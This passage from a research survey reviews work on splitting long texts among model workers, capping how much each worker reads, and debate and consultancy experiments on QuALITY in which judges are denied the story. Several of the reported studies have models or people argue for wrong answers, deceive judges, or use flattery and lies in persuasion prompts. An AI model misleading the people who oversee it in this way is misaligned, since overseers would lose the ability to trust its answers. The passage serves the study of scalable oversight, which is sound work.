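| Four-option questions (accuracy) | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a book (ROUGE, overlap with a reference summary) | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Identify a character (accuracy) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting the text helped both models on five of the six tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On the number-finding task, GPT-4o scored 0.33 when given the whole list. Llama scored higher with split text, although GPT-4o was the stronger model at every length from 1,000 tokens up.

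Choosing the best piece size after seeing the scores makes splitting look better than it is. With pieces of 64,000 tokens, Llama scored 0.41 on the open questions, well below the 0.56 it got from reading the whole text. This is less of a problem in practice, because Xu and colleagues found that trying each size on five documents was usually enough to pick the best size or one nearly as good.

They put key lookup in the trivial regime because the score hardly changed with the size of the pieces. That label seems odd, because Llama scored 0.15 when given the whole text and 1.00 when the text was split. Whether a task is trivial evidently depends on the model and on how much text it processes at once.

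The character task is the closest of the six to a hard question about a story. Xu and colleagues hid one character's name in a script with many characters and asked the model who it was. The clues are in how the others talk to this person throughout the script. Llama did better with larger pieces of text, scoring 0.04 with pieces of 1,000 tokens and 0.17 with pieces of 64,000. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference, as one would expect if the clues are far apart.

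This is good evidence that splitting the script does harm, but weak evidence about how much, because even the whole-text readers got fewer than one in five right. A whole-text reader that scored 90% would show how much accuracy splitting loses. It might also show that, for this task, splitting becomes the better method only at a far greater length, or never does.

### A worked example of the crossover

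Some invented numbers show what the crossover means for short stories. Let T be the length in thousands of tokens. Suppose the single reader's loss is 0.000002T² and the loss from splitting is 0.0004T. The two are equal when

0.000002T² = 0.0004T, so T = 0.0004 / 0.000002 = 200,

which is a text of 200,000 tokens. Each expected score, as a share of the ideal, is e raised to minus the loss.

| Length of text | Single reader's loss | Loss from splitting | Single reader's score | Score with splitting |
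|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 99.995% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.02 | 0.04 | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| 400,000 tokens | 0.32 | 0.16 | 72.6% | 85.2% |

At 400,000 tokens, splitting the text beats reading it whole by almost 13 points, a difference that a small study would be enough to detect. At 5,000 tokens, the length of a typical QuALITY story, reading it whole is ahead by a fifth of a point, which is too small to detect even with the full set of test questions.

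A short-story experiment wouldn't help us predict the crossover either. Suppose a different model's loss grows ten times as fast, at 0.00002T². Its crossover comes at 20,000 tokens instead of 200,000, which would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to split up a report. But on a 5,000-token story, it scores 99.95% and the first model scores 99.995%, because the loss that splitting is supposed to reduce is still tiny at that length.

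Short stories can, in principle, show what is lost by splitting a text, because even the first cut causes some loss. For example, Laitenberger and colleagues found losses with gists and summaries that were much larger than my invented figure of 0.2 points would suggest.

 

The crossover also depends on how good the models are, and Xu and colleagues used models from 2024. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 74.5 to 71.8, an added loss of only 0.037 between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. If that loss grew with the square of the length, and the loss from splitting were the same as in the example, the crossover would move from 200,000 tokens to about 700,000. If it grew linearly, splitting would never catch up. This is a rough calculation across different tasks, and it ignores that a better model is also a better worker. If the loss from splitting fell by the same factor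 as the loss from reading the text whole, the crossover would stay at 200,000 tokens.

### Recursive Language Models

Xu and colleagues cut texts into equal pieces regardless of the question. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide the text.

The text is stored as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context window. At first the model receives only details such as the text's length and how it begins. It then writes short programs, receives a shortened version of their output, and writes more. A program might search for every mention of "festival", print the surrounding lines, or cut the text into a thousand pieces and call another copy of the model on each one. The results go into variables too, so they don't fill the window. The process stops when the model has stored a final answer.

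This looks much like Ought's thought experiment, with the person at the computer replaced by a model that can call any number of assistants. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of levels of assistants allowed. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, the models it calls can also run code and call other models. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5, which called the smaller GPT-5-mini.

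Two of their tests are especially informative. Each of the 20 questions in OOLONG-Pairs asks for all the pairs of entries in a list that meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. The inputs are about 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's 272,000-token window. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions, each requiring facts from several documents in a set of 1,000 that totals 6 to 11 million tokens.

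| Method (GPT-5) | OOLONG-Pairs (F1) | BrowseComp-Plus (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text directly | 0.1 | 0.0 (text too long) |
| Summarising whenever the window fills up | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 4.8 | 94.0 |
| Recursive Language Model, depth 0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Recursive Language Model, depth 1 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| Recursive Language Model, depth 2 | 65.5 | 92.0 |
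| Recursive Language Model, depth 3 | 76.0 | 92.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of the benefit came from being able to search the text with code. The answer to each question is in a handful of documents, so the main task is to find them. Calling other models added three or four points, and a coding agent did slightly better still.

On OOLONG-Pairs, the calls mattered much more, raising the score from 43.9 to 76.0. The crossover here must be below 32,000 tokens, much shorter than the invented example would suggest. Divided reading explains only part of the gap between 0.1 and 76.0, because GPT-5 also lacked a way to write a very long answer. In one run the answer was a list of 10,731 pairs, which a program can produce with a loop but a model that answers directly has to write out in full.

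Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on three tasks at lengths from about 8,000 tokens upwards. The recursive system was consistently better beyond about 16,000 tokens, but GPT-5 did slightly better on the shortest inputs by reading the text directly. All the texts in QuALITY are at or below the short end of that range.

### Trying recursion with other models

A small replication suggests that a model that already reads well can do much worse when made to delegate. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested the same system with two open models, using 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, a related test in which the answer depends on nearly every line, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% by reading directly, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. The inputs were at most 65,536 tokens, about half the length of those Zhang and colleagues used for OOLONG.

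DeepSeek v3.2's score instead rose from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1, but this gain may have little to do with reading. When Wang checked the answers behind the 0%, the model had answered correctly but in long explanations, which the marking program rejected. On a simple search for one hidden phrase, DeepSeek's score fell from 100% to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and the average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 at depth 2. With so few questions and one run of each, the exact figures don't mean much, but Kimi K2's fall of more than 26 points is hard to dismiss.

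Some of these failures look like inexperience. For instance, Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of code instead of an answer. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained models to delegate to copies of themselves, rewarding each copy for doing its own part of the job. On questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, the model trained to delegate scored 0.320 on average, compared with 0.203 for a model trained to work alone. Almost all successful attempts used a single layer of helpers.

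However, the model working alone searched the transcripts for keywords instead of reading them whole. The training service allowed at most 32,000 tokens of context, and the transcripts were at least 55,000 tokens long, so the model could never read a full transcript during training and learned to rely on keyword searches. It kept using them in the final test, even though its window was then 256,000 tokens. The comparison shows that reading a text in pieces is better than searching it for keywords. It doesn't show when splitting would beat reading the text whole for a model that has learned to read the whole transcript.

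### How far recursion can shrink the context

All of these results depend on particular models. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, asked what recursion could achieve in principle. Besides writing text, their model can call a fresh copy of itself on a subtask and return an answer to the copy that called it. When a copy returns, the system discards its working and keeps only the answer. It also stores copies waiting for an answer outside the context window, so only the active copy needs to fit.

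According to the main theorem, if each active context has length proportional to S, where S is at least the input length, a recursive model can solve any problem that a conventional computer could solve in a number of steps exponential in S. A model that reasons in one unbroken sequence would need an exponentially longer context to solve all the same problems.

In the proof, a call works out what the machine was doing at one step by calling copies of itself to work out the step before, and so on back to the start. Each copy has to keep track only of the input, the step number and a position in the machine's memory. For a computation of a billion steps, the step number takes about 30 binary digits, so each context needs the input plus some small multiple of 30 tokens. By Yang and colleagues' bounds, running the same computation in one unbroken sequence would need a context of at least roughly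 the square root of a billion, or about 30,000 tokens, and possibly far more.

The exponential saving requires very deep recursion. If the number of levels is fixed, a recursive model can solve only what a single model could solve by repeatedly summarising its own working. Deep recursion can also be extremely slow, since different copies may repeat the same query many times.

The theorem shows that every computable problem can be decomposed into small pieces, which in one sense vindicates factored cognition. But the pieces in the proof are questions such as what was in memory cell 512 at step 9,041, and a person who checked one would learn nothing about whether the final answer made sense. The theorem also assumes that every copy works perfectly. If each copy were right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

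Yang and colleagues tested a more natural decomposition on the game of Go, using a four-by-four board. They trained three small, equally sized models to decide whether the player to move could force a win. One reasoned recursively, one wrote an ordinary chain of thought, and one worked in a single context but could erase what it no longer needed. On positions like those in training, all three gave the right verdict at least 96% of the time. But the recursive model backed up a correct verdict with a valid proof in 96.9% of cases, compared with 81.6% for the chain of thought and 90.6% for the model that could erase. As with the factored reasoning that Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied, comparing only the final answers would have missed most of the difference.

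For questions about stories, the important condition in the theorem is that S must be at least the length of the input. Every copy in the proof receives the entire input, and recursion shortens only the intermediate reasoning. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion can't make a context shorter than the text a call has to read, so it doesn't by itself help to find a fact hidden in a long document. A QuALITY question requires a lot of reading and, for most readers, fairly little intermediate reasoning. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that ten workers who each see a tenth of a story can answer such a question.

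## Limiting how much each worker may read

Only an experiment can show whether ten workers can answer a question about a story that none of them has read in full. Current models make this experiment awkward because any worker could read the whole story. The experimenter has to prevent that, usually by capping how much text each worker receives or how long each may spend reading it.

A cap on how much each worker may read is an imposed limit, which differs from a real one in that the experimenter can remove it. Without a 1,000-token cap, a current model would read the other 4,000 tokens and probably get the answer right. Removing the cap would not help a 2021 model that can only process 512 tokens, because it could not read the extra text.

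Technical definitions don't always separate a model's own limit from one imposed by the settings it runs under. *You don't need long context* (2026) treats either as the size of the context window. The 32,000-token limit under which Gandhi and colleagues trained their model is a borderline case, since they hadn't chosen it and couldn't lift it, although the model could read far more.

### Books too long for GPT-3

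GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens. A novel of 100,000 words is about 65 times as long. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise such novels. Software cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, typically after three rounds of combining. With each passage it also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, so a worker summarising part of chapter 20 had some information about chapter 19.

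The labellers who trained the model also worked on one small step at a time. They wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and they judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. Above the lowest level, that text was itself made up of summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting labellers consult the book, but decided against it because the models had short context windows and it would have added complexity.

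The labellers could read a whole novel, but it took them over 12 hours on average, plus an hour or more to write a summary. That is over fifty times as long as one small step took. In the time needed for 100,000 small judgements, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists quicker evaluation as the first advantage of the method and the ability to summarize books of unlimited length as the third. A larger context window would have removed the need for a method that handles unlimited length, but not the need for quicker evaluation.

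To test the model, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen, and rated summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 a little over 5% of the time and a 5 over 15% of the time. Summaries written by people were clearly better on average. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary.

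Some of the mistakes clearly came from splitting. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the model, which had only that passage, took this for a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes it plain that the request is for a dance. Other mistakes are harder to explain, such as a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. Perhaps the fact was dropped between levels of summary, or perhaps GPT-3 was poor at deciding what mattered. Nobody could find out by giving GPT-3 the whole book, because the book was too long for its context window.

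Workers also did much better when they knew the purpose of their work. Wu and colleagues took 100 of NarrativeQA's questions about books and film scripts and judged that ordinary summaries of the whole text correctly answered 10 of them. When they instead gave the model the question at every step and told it to answer or pass on whatever was relevant, the number rose to 29, but the model had to go through the whole text again for each question.

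### Short problems that GPT-3 could not solve

A worker can also have a real limit that has nothing to do with length. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, which takes up a tiny part of its context window. In the decomposed version, the model worked outwards from the innermost brackets and wrote down each step. In a second experiment, with functions defined in terms of other functions, the model answered separate queries, first to list the values it needed and then to combine them.

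| Levels of nesting | Arithmetic, answered directly | Arithmetic, step by step | Functions, answered directly | Functions, separate queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Decomposition helped every time, but scores fell quickly as nesting increased, since one wrong step can spoil the answer. EleutherAI also checked whether the model was simply benefiting from the extra computation in a longer response. When the model was given blank spaces to process instead of written steps, it scored 13.90% at one level of nesting, slightly worse than when it answered directly.

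Splitting a problem into steps helps little if the worker can't do the individual steps. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five options each, GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% with or without worked reasoning, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suspects that the dataset was noisy and that the individual steps were too hard, because the model often had to infer relationships such as distance being speed multiplied by time.

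### People working against the clock

Ought imposed a harsh limit in its SAT sessions, where each workspace lasted 90 seconds. It also ran an experiment with a gentler limit from September to November 2018. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and then passed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the puzzle. Ninety-eight people signed up, and participants made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, four of which they solved.

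In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, one player remembered opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the player's full ten minutes. The player made more progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

Ought concluded that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone, but how much of the failure came from dividing the work is less clear. The 281 attempts averaged seven per puzzle, or 70 minutes, and participants spent much of that time catching up. Ought also acknowledged that some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles even with no time limit. To separate the two causes, Ought would have needed to know how often the same people solved the same puzzles alone.

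The study by Bowman and colleagues, which limited participants' time with the stories, included more of the necessary comparisons. Participants could question a language model that had the whole story in its context window, and they knew that the model was helpful but unreliable. A second group used the same model, without a time limit, on MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. This group's limit was real, because they didn't know enough about subjects such as law or medicine.

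| | Stories, five minutes | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model alone | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| One person with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Estimate for experts | 93.5% | 90.0% |

On both tasks, people with the model did better than people or the model alone. The gain over unaided people was 28 points for the stories and 18 for the exam questions. One likely reason is that participants could check the model's answers against the story. They could ask the model for a quotation and search for it, or search for an unusual phrase from its answer, such as "radium gun". People answering exam questions in an unfamiliar subject couldn't check answers this way, and they sometimes accepted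 confident falsehoods. If so, limiting reading time makes a method look better than it would when the person lacks knowledge. But the two groups were small and consisted of different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bowman and colleagues told the participants the right answer after every question, which no one could do in real oversight. But each person answered with the model first and alone afterwards, so practice should have helped the unaided scores. The story experiment also isn't a pure test of decomposition, because the people were short of time but their assistant could read everything.

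### Agents with less room than they could have

In 2026 several groups capped the context windows of capable models, mostly to study software agents. An agent that works for hours builds up a history of commands and results that eventually fills any window, and its designers want to know how well it performs with a smaller one.

*Context Language Models* (2026) uses such a cap to test how well an agent manages its context window. The agent has a limit of 32,768 tokens and receives a long series of instructions, for instance to store or change values that it must report later. None of this requires inference, so an agent that could keep everything would answer every query. By design, each instruction fits into a fifth of the usable window and everything worth keeping fits into half of it, so an agent that fails has managed its window badly. The paper measures difficulty as "context pressure",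 the total input divided by the limit. By that measure, the pressure of an average QuALITY story under a 1,000-token cap is about 5.2.

A question about a story is harder to divide among workers, because one worker can't always tell what is worth keeping until another has read a later passage.

The choice of baseline can change the size of an apparent gain. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) gave coding agents 199 tasks under a 32,000-token cap, stopped any run that went over, and graded whatever the agent had produced. An agent that compressed its older observations and kept only the latest three in full solved 42 tasks. An agent with similar training that kept its whole history as text solved 22, and one that deleted older observations solved 26. The original agent, without this training, solved 31. The compressing agent therefore solved nearly twice as many tasks as the one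 that kept its whole history, but about a third more than the original agent.

A cap can also make an agent less dependable before it makes the task impossible. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) compared a fixed agent using windows of several sizes with the same agent keeping its full history. With smaller windows, the agent passed fewer tasks and took more steps. The share of tasks it passed on all three attempts fell faster than the share it passed at least once, so counting a task as solved after any success would understate the effect.

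### Four scores and the gap recovered

To test decomposition on short stories under a cap, a researcher needs four scores, all on the same questions:

- L, the limited worker alone: one model that reads only as much as the cap allows.
- D, the limited workers with decomposition: several copies of that model, each under the cap, whose reports a coordinator combines.
- W, the whole-text reader: the same model without the cap.
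- C, the ceiling: 93.5% for QuALITY, if the estimate from careful readers is right.

The gap recovered is the share of what the cap took away that decomposition gives back:

gap recovered = (D − L) / (W − L).

Take an average story of 5,159 tokens and a cap of 1,000. Five workers could cover only 5,000 tokens, so the story needs six. Suppose that one worker with one piece answers 55% of the questions correctly, six workers with a coordinator answer 75%, and the whole-text reader answers 90%. Then

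(75 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 20 / 35 ≈ 57%.

Dividing the story accounts for the loss of the other 15 points. The whole-text reader scored only 3.5 points below the ceiling. If it had scored 60%, recovering most of the gap would be less of an achievement, because both methods would be poor.

The question, the options and the instructions also count toward the cap. If they take 150 tokens, each worker has room for 850 tokens of story, so the researcher needs seven workers.

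The percentage is also less precise than it looks, because it combines the sampling error of three scores. With 200 separate questions for each condition, the standard error of the 57% is about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Using all 2,086 development questions for each condition would reduce the standard error to about 3 points, or somewhat more if errors cluster within stories. The standard error grows when W and L are close together. If they are 90 and 86, a two-point change in D moves the gap recovered by 50 percentage points.

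The limited worker alone is the easiest of the four to set up badly. In the example, it read an arbitrary piece of the story. Software could instead pick the most relevant 1,000 tokens for it, and Jayraj and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o suggest that this would help a lot. If this raised L to 78%, the gap recovered would be (75 − 78) / (90 − 78), or −25%, and the six workers would be a waste of effort. It seems right to report both baselines, because anyone with a capped model and a story would try a search first. One could object, though, that the worker isn't really limited when software has searched the whole story for it.

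When the whole-text reader is weak, the share of the gap recovered can exceed 100%. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, taking the model's best score, 66.9%, as W gives (76.8 − 48.6) / (66.9 − 48.6), or 154%, because people working with the model caught some of its mistakes. With careful human readers as the reference, the figure is 63%. That reference is a majority vote, though, so it is fairer to use votes throughout, which gives (86.0 − 50.0) / (93.5 − 50.0), or 83%. A reader who saw only one of these three percentages could easily misunderstand the experiment.

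### What a cap leaves in place

Capping how much a worker can read does not reduce its ability. A capped GPT-4o can still recognise sarcasm in its piece of the story, guess what probably came before, and write a sensible note about the piece. GPT-3 had the opposite limitation in EleutherAI's experiments, where it could see the whole problem but lacked the skill to solve it. A decomposition that recovers 57% of the gap for capable workers might recover nothing for workers that misunderstand their own passages.

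The worker can also use what it learned in training. Wu and colleagues had their model summarise a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters had new names. The model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", although Voldemort was one of the renamed characters. On NarrativeQA, GPT-3 with a few worked examples and no story text matched or nearly matched the best published systems. A worker given only the last page of a QuALITY story may likewise have learned something about the first page in training. A researcher can estimate how much this matters by adding a condition with a cap of zero, in which the model sees only the question and its options.

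The coordinator can get around the cap if the workers' reports are long enough. If each of six workers may write 800 tokens, the coordinator receives up to 4,800 tokens, or 93% of the story's length. The workers could copy out their pieces, D would then be close to W, and the experiment would show only that a model can read a story in six instalments. Unlimited follow-up questions cause the same problem.

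The remedy is to limit how much the coordinator reads too. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, it could read six 140-token reports and have 160 tokens left for the question and instructions. Ought favoured a tighter limit of about 400 characters, or some 70 words, into and out of each workspace.

However, short reports can leave out important evidence. In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had people check claims about film reviews using short quotations. A critic would sometimes take a whole paragraph to make a film sound good, with no single sentence that showed it. The reviews ran to perhaps 5,000 characters and the quotations to about 200, so the evidence often didn't fit. A worker reporting on one piece of a story would have the same difficulty conveying a slow change in how two characters speak to each other. Limiting the length of reports can therefore matter as much as limiting how much each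 worker reads.

Models may also do badly under a cap because they have had little practice at sharing work. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that models only weakly tend to split up a document sensibly, and that a modest amount of trial and error didn't teach them to. The researchers first had to train the model on examples of decomposition. A low D from an untrained model could mean that the story is hard to divide or that the workers have never learned to write useful notes.

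### Why cap a capable model at all

The limit is artificial because the worker could read the whole story, but that also makes the result easier to interpret. In the example, the same model scored 90% on the whole story and 75% in pieces. The 15-point drop must come from dividing the text and passing notes, since a general inability to understand fiction would have lowered both scores. Wu and colleagues could not make this comparison in 2021. Researchers with a current model that can hold the memoir could compare a summary from a single reading with one built up from passages, to see whether splitting the text makes the summary more likely to omit the presidency.

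Researchers can also adjust an imposed limit. If they suspect that the 57% result is specific to the 1,000-token cap, they can repeat the experiment with other caps. The scores below are invented and assume that the whole-text reader scores 90% at every cap.

| Cap per worker | Workers needed | Limited worker alone | With decomposition | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 11 | 45% | 60% | 33% |
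| 1,000 tokens | 6 | 55% | 75% | 57% |
| 2,000 tokens | 3 | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| 4,000 tokens | 2 | 85% | 89% | 80% |

With these numbers, testing only the 4,000-token cap would suggest that decomposition recovers four-fifths of the gap, while testing only the 500-token cap would suggest a third. The whole series shows that the notes work reasonably well until the pieces shrink below about 1,000 tokens, which might be roughly the length of a scene. If factored cognition is right about small pieces of work, better instructions or training should lower that threshold. If the score always collapses at about the same size, some of the questions probably depend on reading a scene as a whole.

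A series like this is less informative about much longer texts. A story of 5,159 tokens under a 1,000-token cap and an archive of 1.3 million tokens under a 256,000-token window have about the same context pressure, and each would need six workers. But each worker on the archive has to reduce a quarter of a million tokens to a note, and may be reading past its effective context length. To test for these effects, the researcher would have to lengthen the text as well as tighten the cap.

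## Hiding the story from the judge

Capped workers each get a piece of the story, but in most debate experiments the judge (the person or model that chooses the answer) isn't given the story. Two experts read all of it and argue for different answers, and the judge sees only their arguments and the sentences they quote.

A longer context window doesn't close this information gap, because the rules keep the judge from reading the story. A judge with room for ten million tokens could still read only the debate. This restriction is also the only thing that makes the question hard for a present-day model, which could otherwise read the story in seconds and would usually answer correctly. The hidden story therefore has to stand for something else, usually knowledge that a future AI system has and its overseer has no time to learn.

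### Short debates in 2022

The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY let the judge see the story, but only for a limited time. In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had defended.

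The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They saw either the story alone, the story with both writers' extracts, or the story with the extracts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments didn't help, and a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

One possible explanation was that the writers never replied to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments. They gave 16 judges up to five minutes for each judgement and allowed them to abstain. The judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with only the story and the extracts, 72.8% with the arguments added, and 72.2% with the replies added as well. The differences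 were not statistically significant, and the arguments still made no significant difference after the researchers changed the scoring to reward abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

Judges in the single-turn study needed a debate less than judges in later studies did. They could click on an extract to see its place in the story and read the surrounding lines, so they had some chance of noticing a misleading quotation without an opponent to point it out.

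### Charging the judge for every round

Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers used only questions from the HARD subset that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that seemed to need more than a sentence or two of evidence. The judge had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

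The stories averaged 6,300 tokens, or 27,700 characters. In each speech a debater could write 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could invent one. After every round the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. A judge who is 90% sure of the wrong answer has given the right one only 10%, and scores −3.42. With a logarithmic score, judges do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. (The scores counted only towards a leaderboard, since everyone was paid by the hour.)

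Michael and colleagues penalized length because a judge in a long enough debate could end up reading the whole story. The two debaters together could reveal at most 500 characters per round, or 1.8% of an average story, so full disclosure would take about 55 rounds. Without a penalty, a judge could wait for all of them and then answer as an expert, and the experiment would have shown only that reading a story helps. Under the scoring rule, that judge would lose about 2.75 points for length, while a judge who answered "50–50" at the start would lose only one. Even 20 extra rounds, which would reveal little more than a third of the story, would carry a one-point penalty.

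Judges in fact stopped early. The average debate between people lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and could write and quote twice as much per speech as a debater, so that the judge could receive the same amount in each round. The experts in both procedures were either humans or GPT-4, and the judges were always human.

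| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge chose the right answer | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round (characters, out of 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate under debate than under consultancy, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling for these questions at 92.5%. If an unaided judge would get 50%, debate closed 80% of the gap to that ceiling and consultancy closed 56%. The experiment wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 only after several months, and the group of debaters changed over time.

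However, only human debate had an average score above −1. In the other three conditions, judges would have scored higher on average by answering "50–50" before the conversation began.

With GPT-4 as the expert, there was no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). So consultancy with GPT-4 probably looked as good as debate because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, which may not hold for later models.

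### Models as debaters and judges

Debate between models did work a few months later. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round the two debaters simultaneously wrote speeches of at most 150 words each. A consultant got 300 words per round, so every transcript was limited to 900 words, about a sixth as long as a typical story. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched.

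The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For every speech, a debater wrote 16 drafts, and another copy that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. In the main experiment with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
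| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (expected) |

The model judge was as capable as the debaters, so the gap between 48% and 92.5% is due entirely to missing information. Debate recovered about 60% of that gap, and consultancy about 13%. The 48% score also suggests that the judge did not remember these old public-domain stories from its training, since it would then have done better than chance without any help.

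The human figures are a little harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues took the 89% from the untimed readers in the original QuALITY study. They selected their own questions more strictly and expected careful readers to do better on them. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions. Debate clearly helped people, but we can't say precisely how much of the gap it recovered.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. When both debaters get better at arguing, the one with the right answer seems to improve more. In a consultancy, no one argues for the right answer when the consultant is wrong.

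Researchers have continued to hide the stories from models that could easily read them. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) ran debates on QuALITY between Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters, and the judge model never saw the text. They started with 35 sets of debating instructions, such as to use logic, flattery or lies, and improved them over 20 generations by discarding the worse half and rewriting the better half. One version of the experiment kept instructions if the debaters using them won, and the other kept them if two debaters following them led the judge to the right answer.

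The instructions selected for winning usually lost less accuracy on new questions than those selected for accuracy, by a margin of up to about 14 percentage points. Some training sets were tiny, with as few as three questions. With 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, the instructions selected for accuracy lost slightly less. This experiment needed a judge that hadn't read the story, because one that had could have ignored the debaters, and the debates would then have given little basis for choosing between instructions.

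Reedi and colleagues also chose the shortest texts first. That would defeat the purpose of a capped-reading experiment, since a short enough story fits under the cap. But length hardly matters when the judge sees none of the text, as long as the debaters have enough material to quote. QuALITY remains useful for these experiments, however much a model can read, because its questions have plausible wrong answers and its stories are obscure.

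### Tasks with and without a hidden text

If debate works because opponents expose each other's mistakes, it should also help a judge who isn't missing any text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions per task, each with two possible answers. In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

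Three of the tasks had a text that only the debaters could read. Two were QuALITY and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA's graduate-level science questions, with an expert's explanation of the right answer as the hidden text.

Five tasks had no hidden text. They covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA again, without the explanation. The ninth task combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

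The most informative comparison is between a judge who reads a debate and the same judge answering alone, without any hidden text.

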